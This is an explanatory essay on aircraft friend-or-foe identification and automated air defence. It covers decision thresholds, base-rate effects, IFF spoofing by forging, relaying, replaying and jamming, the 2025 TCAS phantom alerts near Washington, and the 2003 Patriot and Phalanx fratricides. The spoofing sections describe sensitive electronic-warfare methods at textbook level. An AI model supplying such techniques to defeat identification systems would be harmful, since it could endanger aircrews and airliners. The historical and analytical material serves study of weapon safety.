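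Non-cooperative identification has an advantage when equipment is scarce, because a fighter with a good sensor can identify enemies whether or not others carry the same sensor. The benefit therefore grows roughly with the number of fighters that have one. In 1993, most of the experts whom the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed thought that no single passive sensor, one that detects signals without sending any, would be enough, but that combining several might work in future. Sensors and computers have improved greatly since then, but better sensors do not solve the problem of both sides flying the same aircraft with the same equipment.

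Crews also use what they know about the battle, such as where friendly units are and where those units have been ordered to go. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a computer simulation of land combat in which fratricide disappeared if the forces had perfect IFF, or if they had no IFF but knew exactly where all their own units were. Perfect knowledge of either kind is unattainable, but the result shows why a force can reduce fratricide without improving its transponders. An autonomous weapon benefits only if somebody supplies it with current positions and flight plans and its software uses them.

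### What to do with an unknown

Some tracks remain unknown even with all this evidence, so the rules of engagement must set a default for whether to treat them as hostile until shown friendly or friendly until shown hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment describes how two kinds of air defence came to use opposite defaults.

The US Navy used the stricter default for aircraft carriers. In wartime, defenders assumed that an aircraft approaching a carrier was hostile unless it showed that it was friendly, or at least not a threat. A carrier holds thousands of people and dozens of aircraft, and one attacker that gets through can put it out of action for a long time.

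NATO's planned defence of Europe had the opposite default. Defenders presumed that an unknown aircraft might be a friend and waited for positive evidence that it was hostile, because the sky would be full of friendly aircraft coming from many directions. They could also rely on several layers of defence. An intruder would first meet fighters, then perhaps a belt of missiles, then more fighters, and finally the guns and short-range missiles around its target, so if one layer let it pass, the next might stop it. Most of the targets were also spread out, so losing one would matter far less than losing a carrier.

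Shooting down a friend is equally bad in both places, but letting an enemy pass is much worse near a carrier. A little algebra shows how this changes the decision. Let *p* be the probability that an unknown track is hostile, *F* the cost of shooting down a friend, and *E* the cost of letting an enemy go by. The average cost of firing is *(1 − p) × F*, and the average cost of holding fire is *p × E*. Firing therefore costs less when

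*p > F / (F + E)*

In an invented example, shooting down one friendly aircraft counts as a loss of 1, and letting an attacker reach the carrier counts as a loss of 50. The defenders should then fire whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. In the area defence, suppose an attacker would destroy something worth one aircraft, but later layers stop four attackers in five. Letting an attacker pass then means an average loss of only 0.2, so the defenders should fire only if *p* is above 1/1.2, or about 83%.

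If the unknown might be an airliner, a false-hostile error is much worse. With *F* at 100 instead of 1, the carrier's threshold rises from 2% to 67%. Commanders don't actually do this calculation, and there is no formula for how many aircraft a passenger's life is worth. But any default rule implies some view of which error is worse, and by how much.

Tank crews are in a situation more like the carrier's, because they are protecting themselves. Evidence from the Second World War, exercises and tests shows that the tank that shoots first has a substantial advantage. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a sliding scale, on which a shooter who feels safe waits until he is almost certain that the target is an enemy, while one who feels in grave danger fires unless he is almost certain that it is a friend. The programmer of an autonomous weapon could imitate this by lowering the certainty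 required to fire as a track gets closer, but somebody would have to choose the distances and thresholds beforehand.

The default also determines which kind of identification is most useful. A pilot returning to a carrier has to prove he is a friend, so the Navy concentrated on question-and-answer IFF. That helps an area defender much less, because he already presumes that unknowns may be friends. He needs a way to recognise enemies, and without one he would never shoot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* quotes a former pilot who made the same presumption in 2026, saying that flying with a transponder turned off is "not a basis to engage".

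The sample rule has the carrier's default built in, since it fires on a fast, inbound track that gives no valid reply. An area-defence version might read like this:

*If a track is inbound, fast, gives no valid friendly reply and matches a known enemy signature, engage.*

This version is less likely to shoot down a friend with a broken transponder, but it also spares an enemy whose signature nobody has collected.

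### Ninety-five friends and five enemies

A silent aircraft, meaning one that gives no valid reply, may still be friendly. Suppose a weapon is tracking 95 friendly aircraft and five hostile ones, and that each friendly aircraft gives a valid reply 95% of the time while the hostile ones never do. On average, 4.75 friendly aircraft and all five hostile ones will be silent, so about 49% of the silent aircraft will be friendly.

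This happens even though the equipment works 95% of the time, because there are 19 times as many friends as enemies. The 5% of friends whose equipment fails produce almost as many silent tracks as the enemies do. If there were 50 of each, the same equipment would leave 2.5 silent friends and 50 silent enemies, so only about 5% of the silent tracks would be friends. To judge whether a silent track is an enemy, a commander therefore needs some idea of how many enemies are in the air, as well as the percentage of friends who reply.

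The weapon can ask again. If each failure is a matter of chance and independent of the last, 5% of the 4.75 silent friends will miss the second query too, which leaves 0.24. Friends then make up only about 4.5% of the silent tracks. But if all 4.75 have dead transponders, they will be just as silent the second time. In a mixed case, dead transponders might account for one in five of the silent friends and chance for the rest:

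| Why friends are silent | Silent friends after one query | Silent friends after two | Friends as a share of silent tracks after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chance failures | 4.75 | 0.24 | 4.5% |
| One in five has a dead transponder | 4.75 | 1.10 | 18% |
| All have dead transponders | 4.75 | 4.75 | 49% |

In the mixed case, further queries help very little. The 0.95 friends with dead transponders never answer, so friends always make up at least 16% of the silent tracks. A squadron that has loaded the wrong key would have the same effect. Lethal interrogation works better than repeating the query if some of the transponders are in standby, but it can't get a reply from a dead one.

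Neutral aircraft make silence even weaker evidence of hostility. If ten airliners, which can't answer in an encrypted mode, join the 100 military aircraft, the first query leaves 19.75 silent tracks, and only about a quarter of them are hostile. The weapon could query the airliners in a civil mode, but an enemy could send the same reply.

Without the airliners, a track that doesn't answer one query has a 51% chance of being hostile. With the invented figures above, the carrier's defenders, whose threshold is 2%, should fire, while the area defenders, whose threshold is 83%, should hold their fire. If failures to reply are independent, a second silence raises the probability to about 95%, and the area defenders should fire too. If the transponders are dead, the probability stays at 51% and the area defenders should keep waiting.

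In both cases, the weapon detects the same two missing replies. If its programmer wrongly assumed that failures were independent, the weapon will calculate a 95% chance that each silent track is hostile and open fire on a group of aircraft, nearly half of which are friendly.

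## How can identification signals be deceived, and what errors follow?

The friendly units in the last example failed to answer because of bad luck or broken equipment. An enemy can also deliberately prevent friendly units from answering, or make its own aircraft answer as if they were friendly. Most of these methods are decades old and appear in published textbooks, partly because they also work against car keys and bank cards.

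### Passing for a friend

Early in the Second World War, Allied bombers that had strayed from their planned route flew an equilateral triangle before crossing the coast to show that they were not hostile (Ross Anderson, "Electronic and Information Warfare," in *Security Engineering*, 2020). A German pilot who learned the signal could have flown the same triangle. Early IFF sets had the same weakness because they sent a serial number or a code of the day, which an enemy could listen for and then send himself.

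Forging a reply is much harder when the right answer depends on a secret key, because an enemy without the key has to guess. In the encrypted mode of Mark XII, a reply has only 16 possible values, so a single guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. But the interrogator sends 12 to 20 queries in a row, and the chance of guessing 12 answers correctly is 1 in 16¹², or about 1 in 280 trillion.

Forgers have targeted people as well as equipment. During the Second World War, the Allies had German speakers pose as ground controllers and give German night fighters confusing instructions. By the 1980s, according to Anderson, equipment could cut up recordings of an enemy controller's voice and splice them into new orders. A supervisor who distrusts his IFF display and listens for a familiar voice on the radio may therefore hear a forged one.

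An enemy who can't work out the right answer may record a friend giving it and play it back later. Thieves did this to cars in the 1990s, as Anderson explains in another chapter, *Protocols* (2020). They recorded the radio code that locked a car and sent it again once the owner had left. Manufacturers doubled the length of the code and advertised more than four billion combinations, but this didn't stop thieves who copied codes instead of guessing them. It helps to include a new number each time, as encrypted IFF queries do.

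Mode 5 adds a time limit and further checks. John Denker (2017), who says he has no special knowledge of the system, inferred some of these checks in a message to a cryptography mailing list. A reply to one interrogator won't work on another, and if the position in a reply disagrees with the radar track, the reply is probably an echo or a recording. But a friend whose clock is wrong could fail the time check and appear not to have replied.

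Encryption doesn't stop a relay, in which the enemy forwards the query to a real friend and sends back the friend's reply. The reply is new and correct, but it comes from a different aircraft than the one being queried. Anderson illustrates this with a story he calls "MIG-in-the-middle", which he heard from a South African Air Force officer. In the story, set during South Africa's war in Angola in the late 1980s, several MiGs waited in southern Angola until South African bombers raided a target there, then flew openly into the South African air defences. When the defences queried them, the MiGs relayed the query to Angolan batteries, which transmitted it at one of the South African bombers. The bomber's reply was relayed back the same way, and the defences let the MiGs through to bomb a camp in Namibia.

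The story may well be untrue. After Anderson published it, a former officer of South Africa's communications security agency told him that the country's IFF equipment did not yet use cryptography, and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. Anderson now calls the story disputed and keeps it as folklore that shows how a relay works. Other people have told him that similar tricks were important in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East, but he doesn't name these sources or give details.

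Relays are a real problem whether or not that one happened. Anderson points out that a correct reply within 20 milliseconds shows only that somebody with the key is within about 2,000 miles. To narrow this down, the weapon has to time the reply precisely and compare the distance it implies with the radar track. Suppose an enemy bomber is 60 kilometres from a ship and relays the ship's query to a friendly aircraft 100 kilometres further on. The signal travels 60 + 100 + 100 + 60 = 320 kilometres, compared with 120 for a direct exchange. The reply takes 1.07 milliseconds instead of 0.4, as if it came from an aircraft 160 kilometres away. That distance doesn't match the radar track at 60 kilometres, so the ship's software should reject the reply.

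This check is weaker when the friend is close to the bomber. If he is one kilometre away, the reply seems to come from 61 kilometres, which might be close enough for the software to accept. Anderson describes a similar case in which an enemy bomber relays a fighter's query to the fighter's own wingman. The remedy is to include the sender's identity in the encrypted reply, so the fighter pilot sees his wingman's name on a reply from an aircraft that is plainly not his wingman. Mark XII also makes relaying harder by sending its queries in a narrow beam.

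None of these checks can detect an enemy with a working key, because his transponder gives the right answer from the right place. According to Anderson, attackers have rarely broken a military code by mathematics alone. Most successful attacks have targeted the equipment or the keys, as when the Walker family sold American key material to the Soviet Union. Frequent key changes limit the damage. If keys change daily, a captured transponder stops working for the enemy at the next change, unless he also captured later keys.

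Losing a key does more damage when it is shared. Some Volkswagen models relied on a single master key for millions of cars, so a thief who extracted it from one car could break into the others more easily. Friendly forces that share an IFF key have a similar problem. If every aircraft had its own key, losing one would compromise only that aircraft. But each weapon would then need all the keys, or a master key that generates them, which would make a captured weapon far more valuable to an enemy.

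### Making a friend answer

An enemy can also find aircraft by sending its own queries, because a transponder's reply carries further than a radar echo. A radar pulse weakens on the way out and its echo weakens again on the way back, so doubling the distance cuts the echo's strength to a sixteenth. A transponder's reply is a new signal that travels only one way, so doubling the distance cuts its strength to a quarter.

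In January 1944, decrypted German messages showed that German controllers were tracking British and American bombers at twice the normal radar range by triggering their IFF. Anderson writes that the designers of early IFF, who wanted to protect crews from their own side's guns, had not anticipated this. Some experts wanted to abandon IFF because one pilot in a formation of hundreds might ignore orders and leave his set on over enemy territory. If each pilot in a formation of 300 had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one set was on would be 95%.

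The British did the same to the Germans. A German night fighter landed in Scotland in 1943, and British engineers used its transponder, the FuG 25a, to work out how to trigger others like it. From the summer of 1944, some British Mosquito aircraft carried a device called Perfectos, which showed their crews the direction and distance of any German night fighter whose transponder replied. German losses rose sharply, and German commanders told their crews to leave the transponders off until they approached their bases. Tired crews forgot to switch them on, and German anti-aircraft gunners shot down some of their planes.

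In this case, a false query led to fratricide by giving pilots a good reason to stay silent while gunners still relied on them to answer. A false query does not by itself make any weapon misidentify a target.

In the Vietnam War, the US Air Force fitted some F-4 fighters with Combat Tree, equipment that triggered the Soviet-made transponders in North Vietnamese MiGs. A reply gave the American crew positive evidence that an aircraft was an enemy, which a force's own IFF can't provide.

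Encrypted queries make such tricks harder, but an enemy may still record one and replay it. Anderson says that a Mark XII interrogator typically sends about 250 different queries a second, so an eavesdropper can record many of them. Mode 5's short-lived keys make such recordings useless much sooner. The enemy can also wait for a genuine query and take a bearing on the reply. From a distance, a Mode 5 reply looks like random noise to anyone without the code, but Denker notes that a receiver close enough can still pick it out.

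### Silencing friends

Encryption does not prevent jamming, because a jammer only has to drown out the replies. Mode 5's spread signal forces the enemy to use a more powerful jammer, which becomes a target when it transmits. Replies can still be blocked despite both obstacles.

In the earlier example, 95 friends replied 95% of the time and five enemies never did, so about half of the silent tracks were friends. If jamming cuts the friends' reply rate to 60%, an average of 38 friends are silent along with the five enemies, so 88% of the 43 silent tracks are friends. If all 43 are inbound and fast, a weapon following the same sample rule fires on all of them, including the 38 friends.

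Other levels of jamming give these results:

| Friends' reply rate | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Friends as a share of silent tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.75 | 5 | 49% |
| 80% | 19 | 5 | 79% |
| 60% | 38 | 5 | 88% |
| 30% | 66.5 | 5 | 93% |
| 0% | 95 | 5 | 95% |

Even weak jamming makes silence a much less reliable sign of an enemy. When the share of friends that reply falls from 95% to 80%, friends make up nearly four-fifths of the silent tracks instead of about half. A crew might blame that drop on poor equipment. Anderson describes military doctrine shifting from simply having the most powerful transmitter to this kind of subtle disruption, which the victim may not notice.

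The enemy doesn't need to send any bombers either. If only the 95 friends are in the air, every silent track is a friend, so any aircraft the weapon destroys will be friendly.

A designer could have the software count silent tracks. With only ordinary failures, about ten of the 100 should be silent, and rarely more than 15, so 43 would be a clear warning. But the count can't show which 38 of the 43 are friends. Repeating the query may help if the jamming blocks each reply at random, since about 15 friends would still be silent after a second query and about six after a third. If the jammer covers one direction, friends coming from there will stay silent however many queries the weapon sends.

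The invented loss figures from the carrier example also fail to give a sensible answer here. Each silent track has a 12% chance of being hostile, well above the carrier's 2% threshold, so by that standard the defenders should fire at all 43 and expect to lose 38 of their own aircraft, two-fifths of those in the air. The 2% threshold made sense for a single doubtful track, but a commander facing 43 at once would have to weigh the losses together and would have good reason to look for another way to tell the tracks apart.

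The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1993 that, in most circumstances, most shooters would hesitate to fire on a target if their only reason was that it had failed to answer. The sample rule includes no such hesitation, so a programmer would have to add it.

### One false reply among ninety

Now suppose there is no jamming, but one of the five enemies gives a valid reply, whether by forging it, relaying it or using a captured key. On average, about 90 friends also reply, so only about 1% of the replying tracks are hostile. The sample rule spares every track that replies and can't distinguish the enemy from the friends, because his readings are the same as theirs.

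Knowing that one of the replies is false would not help the defenders much. If they fired at any one replying track, they would have about a 1% chance of hitting the enemy, which is below even the carrier's threshold. With two false replies, the chance rises to 2.2%, just above the threshold, and under the invented figures the defenders would fire at every replying track that was inbound and fast. No sane commander would do that, but one who suspects that some replies are false may begin to doubt all of them. IFF would then no longer protect his own pilots, so a false-friend error can lead to false-hostile errors.

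To find the impostor, the software needs other evidence, such as a takeoff from an enemy airfield or a reply carrying the identity of a friendly aircraft that the radar shows somewhere else.

### How the default changes the damage

The same deception can have different results under the sample rule and the area-defence rule:

| What the enemy does | Weapon that fires on unknowns | Weapon that also needs an enemy signature |
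|---|---|---|
| Gives a false friendly reply | Spares an attacker | Spares an attacker, even if it recognises his aircraft |
| Jams friends' replies | Fires on silent friends | Fires only on silent friends that match an enemy signature |
| Sends false queries, so that friends switch off | Fires on friends who forget to switch on again | Usually spares them |

A false reply helps an enemy most under the stricter default, because without it he would almost certainly come under fire. Under the area-defence rule, he might get through without one if nobody has collected his aircraft's signature. Jamming is also most dangerous to friends under the stricter default, while under the area-defence rule it mainly endangers allies who fly the same type of aircraft as the enemy.

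Anderson explains the drawback of requiring both kinds of evidence with an example about launching fighters. If a force launches them whenever either its radar or its infrared sensor detects something, it gets more false alarms. If it waits until both do, an enemy can sneak through more easily, because he only has to defeat one sensor. The area-defence rule has the same weakness. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of giving a convincing reply and, independently, a 20% chance of disguising his signature. The weapon fires only if both tricks fail, which happens 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), so he gets past it 28% of the time.

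### Phantom aircraft over Washington

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), an airliner's last protection against a mid-air collision, depends on replies that nobody can authenticate. It automatically queries nearby aircraft on the same two frequencies as IFF and calculates their distance from the time each reply takes. If another aircraft is getting dangerously close, TCAS instructs the pilots to climb or descend, and they must obey at once, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else.

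Giacomo Longo and colleagues reported the first working radio attacks on TCAS in *On a Collision Course* (2024). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, then acknowledged the weakness in an advisory but said an attack was unlikely outside a laboratory. In *Unknown Target* (2026), Longo, Ratto and colleagues argued that such an attack had already taken place.

Their evidence comes from 1 March 2025, when, for about three hours, aircraft approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received warnings of another aircraft nearby. Eight crews reported TCAS instructions to manoeuvre, and three aircraft broke off their landings. No pilot saw the intruder, although visibility was good enough for some to land by sight, and controllers saw no sign of it on radar.

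TCAS broadcasts some details of the threat when it gives such an order, and Longo and colleagues collected 110 of these messages. In 106 of them, the intruder's reported altitude was exactly 2,300 feet. Its median reported distance from the airliner was 370 metres. The airliners were built over 17 years by two manufacturers, so a fault in all of them was very unlikely. If the reported distances were true, the intruder must have flown alongside one airliner after another without anyone seeing it. Longo and colleagues thought it much more likely that a transmitter on the ground was sending replies that made it seem closer than it was. They built such a transmitter and tested it inside a shielded enclosure, where the transmitter appeared 1.9 kilometres closer than its true distance.

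They also estimated the real transmitter's location. The most likely spot was about 900 metres from the centre of a block of restricted airspace. The estimate assumes a single, stationary transmitter. It also relies on TCAS's direction measurements, which are poor, and about a third of those from the incident were so far off that they had to count as outliers.

The study makes a good case that false replies reached the airliners, but it provides much less information about who sent them and why. In April 2025, Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had traced the false alerts to counter-drone equipment. They wrote that the Secret Service had switched it on at a nearby military site and had gone outside the limits it had agreed with the FAA. At a hearing in March, Senator Ted Cruz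 had already blamed tests by the Secret Service and the Navy, according to FlightGlobal. The Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the area that day, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). This does not rule out that the agency was using the equipment for another purpose.

Longo and colleagues mention the FAA's finding and warn that detecting a false signal does not identify its sender. They still call the incident a cyberattack, which their data do not establish. If the FAA is right, the source was the government's own equipment, and possibly nobody meant to affect the airliners.

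For a comparison with weapons, how TCAS handled the replies matters more than the sender's motive. It had fixed rules about distance and height, and its designers had good reason to make it treat every reply as real, because ignoring a real aircraft could kill hundreds of people, while an unnecessary descent usually wastes only some time and fuel. The false replies met the conditions in the rules, so TCAS issued its instructions. Pilots were still flying the aircraft, but they had been told to follow those instructions.

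The comparison is limited because an encrypted IFF mode would not accept such replies as friendly, and a mistaken descent is far less serious than a mistaken missile launch. The parallel is closest for a weapon that uses civil replies to recognise airliners, since an enemy bomber could send those too. The incident also exposed a risk of supporting older equipment, which military IFF may share. The phantom appeared to have an old type of transponder, which TCAS still accepts so that it can avoid older aircraft. Similarly, if a weapon accepts Mode 4 replies as well as Mode 5 because some allies have not finished upgrading, an enemy can attack the weaker mode.

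### Has a false signal made a weapon fire?

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a false or jammed IFF signal making an autonomous weapon fire. In the German case, human gunners shot down their own side's night fighters. In the Angolan story, the air defences held their fire. TCAS is a system for preventing collisions between aircraft, not a weapon.

Such a case would be hard to recognise. If a weapon shoots down a friendly aircraft whose reply was jammed, the weapon's records may show a track and no reply, as they would if the aircraft's transponder had failed. A successful false reply leaves even less to investigate, because the weapon does not fire. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. Anderson says that after American aircraft bombed British soldiers in Iraq, the authorities in both countries tried to cover up the incidents, partly to protect technical secrets.

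The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence that such spoofing has never happened. Without one, critics who warn of spoofed weapons are reasoning from how the rules work and from what has happened to people and civilian equipment. Nobody can say from public records how often an enemy would succeed.

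## What happened when automated defences met cases their rules did not fit?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, eleven days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The batteries' rules handled both situations badly, and nobody corrected the mistake in time. Investigators did not blame enemy deception for either loss.

Patriot was deployed to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, it had no assignment to defend against aircraft. But batteries could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot's software sorts the objects it tracks into types, largely by how they move, and an object's type affects whether the crew may fire. An aircraft misclassified as a missile can therefore come under rules written for missiles.

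### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado with a crew of two was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft and had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what a Royal Air Force board of inquiry learned about the next minute.

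A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's IFF interrogator queried the track and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire on one in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched. The track was actually an aircraft, and the Patriot missile killed its pilot and navigator instantly.

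The classification rule was too broad. Its criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent towards an air base also matched them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, though a tighter rule could have missed a missile that Iraq had acquired secretly.

The board found that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the software from classifying it as a missile. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, which suggested a fault on the aircraft. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not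 display. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew theirs was broken.

The battery also could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted mode common to all coalition aircraft, because it did not have the codes. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely. How much more likely depends on the fault, since a transponder with no power would not reply in any mode.

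The crew also had no data link to show them what other units were tracking. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the soldiers reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

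This battery was an extreme case of a common problem. Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft did not routinely share their information, because the forces lacked the communication links and the ability to match one sensor's tracks with another's. The Defense Science Board wrote that people tended to assume this sharing took place.

Finally, the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The RAF board considered this crew fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. If the soldiers had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is hard for people who believe a missile is about to hit them. Much like the carrier's defenders in the earlier example, they faced a situation where wrongly holding fire is far worse than wrongly shooting.

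A different outcome at any of these four points might have saved the aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even an unlikely combination of failures could occur. If, for illustration, each of four safeguards failed independently on one flight in ten, all four would fail together on one flight in 10,000, or about four times in 41,000 flights. The real safeguards may not have been independent, because the board suspected that the battery's poor communications had also made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

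US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. His account fits the evidence better. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, so other aircraft probably also failed to respond to identification signals but returned safely.

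The Tornado case involved no jamming, but it is relevant to deliberate jamming because it shows that a missing friend-or-foe reply can lead an automated defence to attack a friendly aircraft, even with a crew at the controls. It doesn't show that an enemy could easily cause such an attack, because the aircraft's path would also have to fit the missile criteria and the crew would have to lack better information.

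### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted the software's decisions checked before any missile was launched. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how they tried to do this. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. Commanders instead left batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, but had them put their launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In simplified form, the rule was now:

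*If the track is a ballistic missile, the mode is automatic and a launcher is ready, fire.*

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had described American Patriots as one of his top concerns. When he was near Karbala, Patriot software showed an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, this was a false track produced by electromagnetic interference.

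The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were already in automatic mode with a ballistic missile track, so they would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. He either didn't know this or forgot it in the rush, and the first available launcher fired. As its missile, a new type called PAC-3, approached the intended point, it used its own seeker to look for a target and found White's aircraft.

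If Hawley is right, the main problem was false readings, not the breadth of the classification rule. On his account, the software was classifying a track that did not belong to White's aircraft, so a friendly reply from White's transponder might not have helped him.

Central Command's summary of its investigation gave a different impression. Investigators found that two batteries had misidentified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the summary did not explain the misidentification. The Defense Science Board likewise described Patriot firing at an aircraft classified as a ballistic missile. Only Hawley explains how this could happen without the radar having mistaken the jet itself for a missile, but he gave his account 14 years later.

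The standby order put a person back in the loop, but the same action prepared the launchers and released a missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, which the board thought there was enough evidence to do. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database.

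### How Patriot crews learned to trust the system

Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person gave permission to start, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks that made sense in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where more objects can be mistaken for one another.

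Hawley's early studies suggested that Patriot's automatic mode was too brittle to use against aircraft. It could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and it gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the mode.

The Gulf War of 1991 changed the Army's view of Patriot's automatic mode. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic to fight Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was proud of Patriot and increasingly relied on the mode. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the dangers of automating air defence, but he could not persuade officials.

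The training that remained consisted largely of what Army investigators later called "rote drills". Soldiers learned to carry out procedures in the right order to qualify for crew duty, but they got too little practice with difficult cases in which the display might be wrong. Hawley compares these crews to the software they supervised, because both could fail when a situation departed from the expected pattern.

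Better training would not remove every difficulty. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how soldiers could be vigilant at the right time when their job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. They also get less practice at the task they must suddenly take over. The soldiers' trust in Patriot is an example of automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in experiments.

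Hawley had a personal stake in this argument because he had warned the Army and been ignored. But the Defense Science Board and the RAF board also found that Patriot crews had learned to trust the system. The shootdowns are therefore evidence against the assumption that a weapon is safe because somebody can stop it. They don't show that human supervisors are useless, since these soldiers had little information and had not been taught to look for this kind of mistake.

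### What changed afterwards

Investigators proposed remedies for all four problems, though each remedy has a limit:

| Problem | Proposed or adopted remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rule too broad | Base the criteria on the known threat | An unknown weapon may not fit them |
| Failed IFF | Test every aircraft's IFF after take-off; warn the pilot of every kind of failure | Jamming can block the reply of a working transponder |
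| Battery cut off | Connect air defence systems and combine their tracks | Equipment may arrive late, or an enemy may jam the links |
| Crew trained to trust the system | Practise similar incidents and teach crews to question a classification | A new situation may differ from those in training |

The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's main actions. The Army added checks to its process for approving engagements. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong.

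But Hawley found in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened training substantially and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. These repeated mistakes are better evidence of a lasting problem than the two shootdowns alone, though he doesn't say how many tests went wrong.

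The most drastic remedy came during the war, after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. The Patriots fired no more missiles in the campaign, but Iraq also launched no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned whether the restriction would have let some through. It was still in place when Hawley wrote.

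### Two accidents with Phalanx

Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, has also hit a friendly ship. On 25 February 1991, the American frigate *Jarrett* was near the battleship *Missouri* off Kuwait when the *Missouri* launched chaff, reflective material that draws radar-guided missiles away from a ship. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, about four rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody was hurt.

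Two accounts agree that Phalanx fired at the chaff but differ on when. The Department of Defense places the firing during a real attack, in which a British ship shot down an Iraqi missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a false alarm later that day, after sailors on another British ship saw smoke from a burning oil well.

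They don't settle why the gun fired. The Department of Defense calls the firing a malfunction without identifying a fault. If the gun was broken, the accident reveals little about its rules. If it was working as designed, its rules did not exclude a friendly decoy or prevent it from firing when another friendly ship was in the way. This is the closest of the four cases to deception, since a decoy meant for an enemy missile attracted a friendly ship's gun. But chaff imitates a target's radar echo, not an IFF reply, and nobody launched it to fool the *Jarrett*.

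In June 1996, a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a radar-reflecting banner as a target for gunnery practice. Both airmen survived. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, which quotes a US Pacific Fleet spokesman, says that the destroyer's crew got the aircraft in their sights instead of the banner. If the crew selected the wrong target, this is weaker evidence about automatic rules than the Patriot cases, but no safeguard in the gun prevented it from firing on the aircraft.

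### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

These accidents should be weighed against the weapons' successes. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

Official claims about Patriot deserve some caution. After the 1991 war, the Army said Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds. It later lowered its estimates to 79% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that government auditors later estimated only 9%. The 2003 figures rest on firmer evidence, because the Defense Science Board counted an interception as a success only if enough other sensors had observed it.

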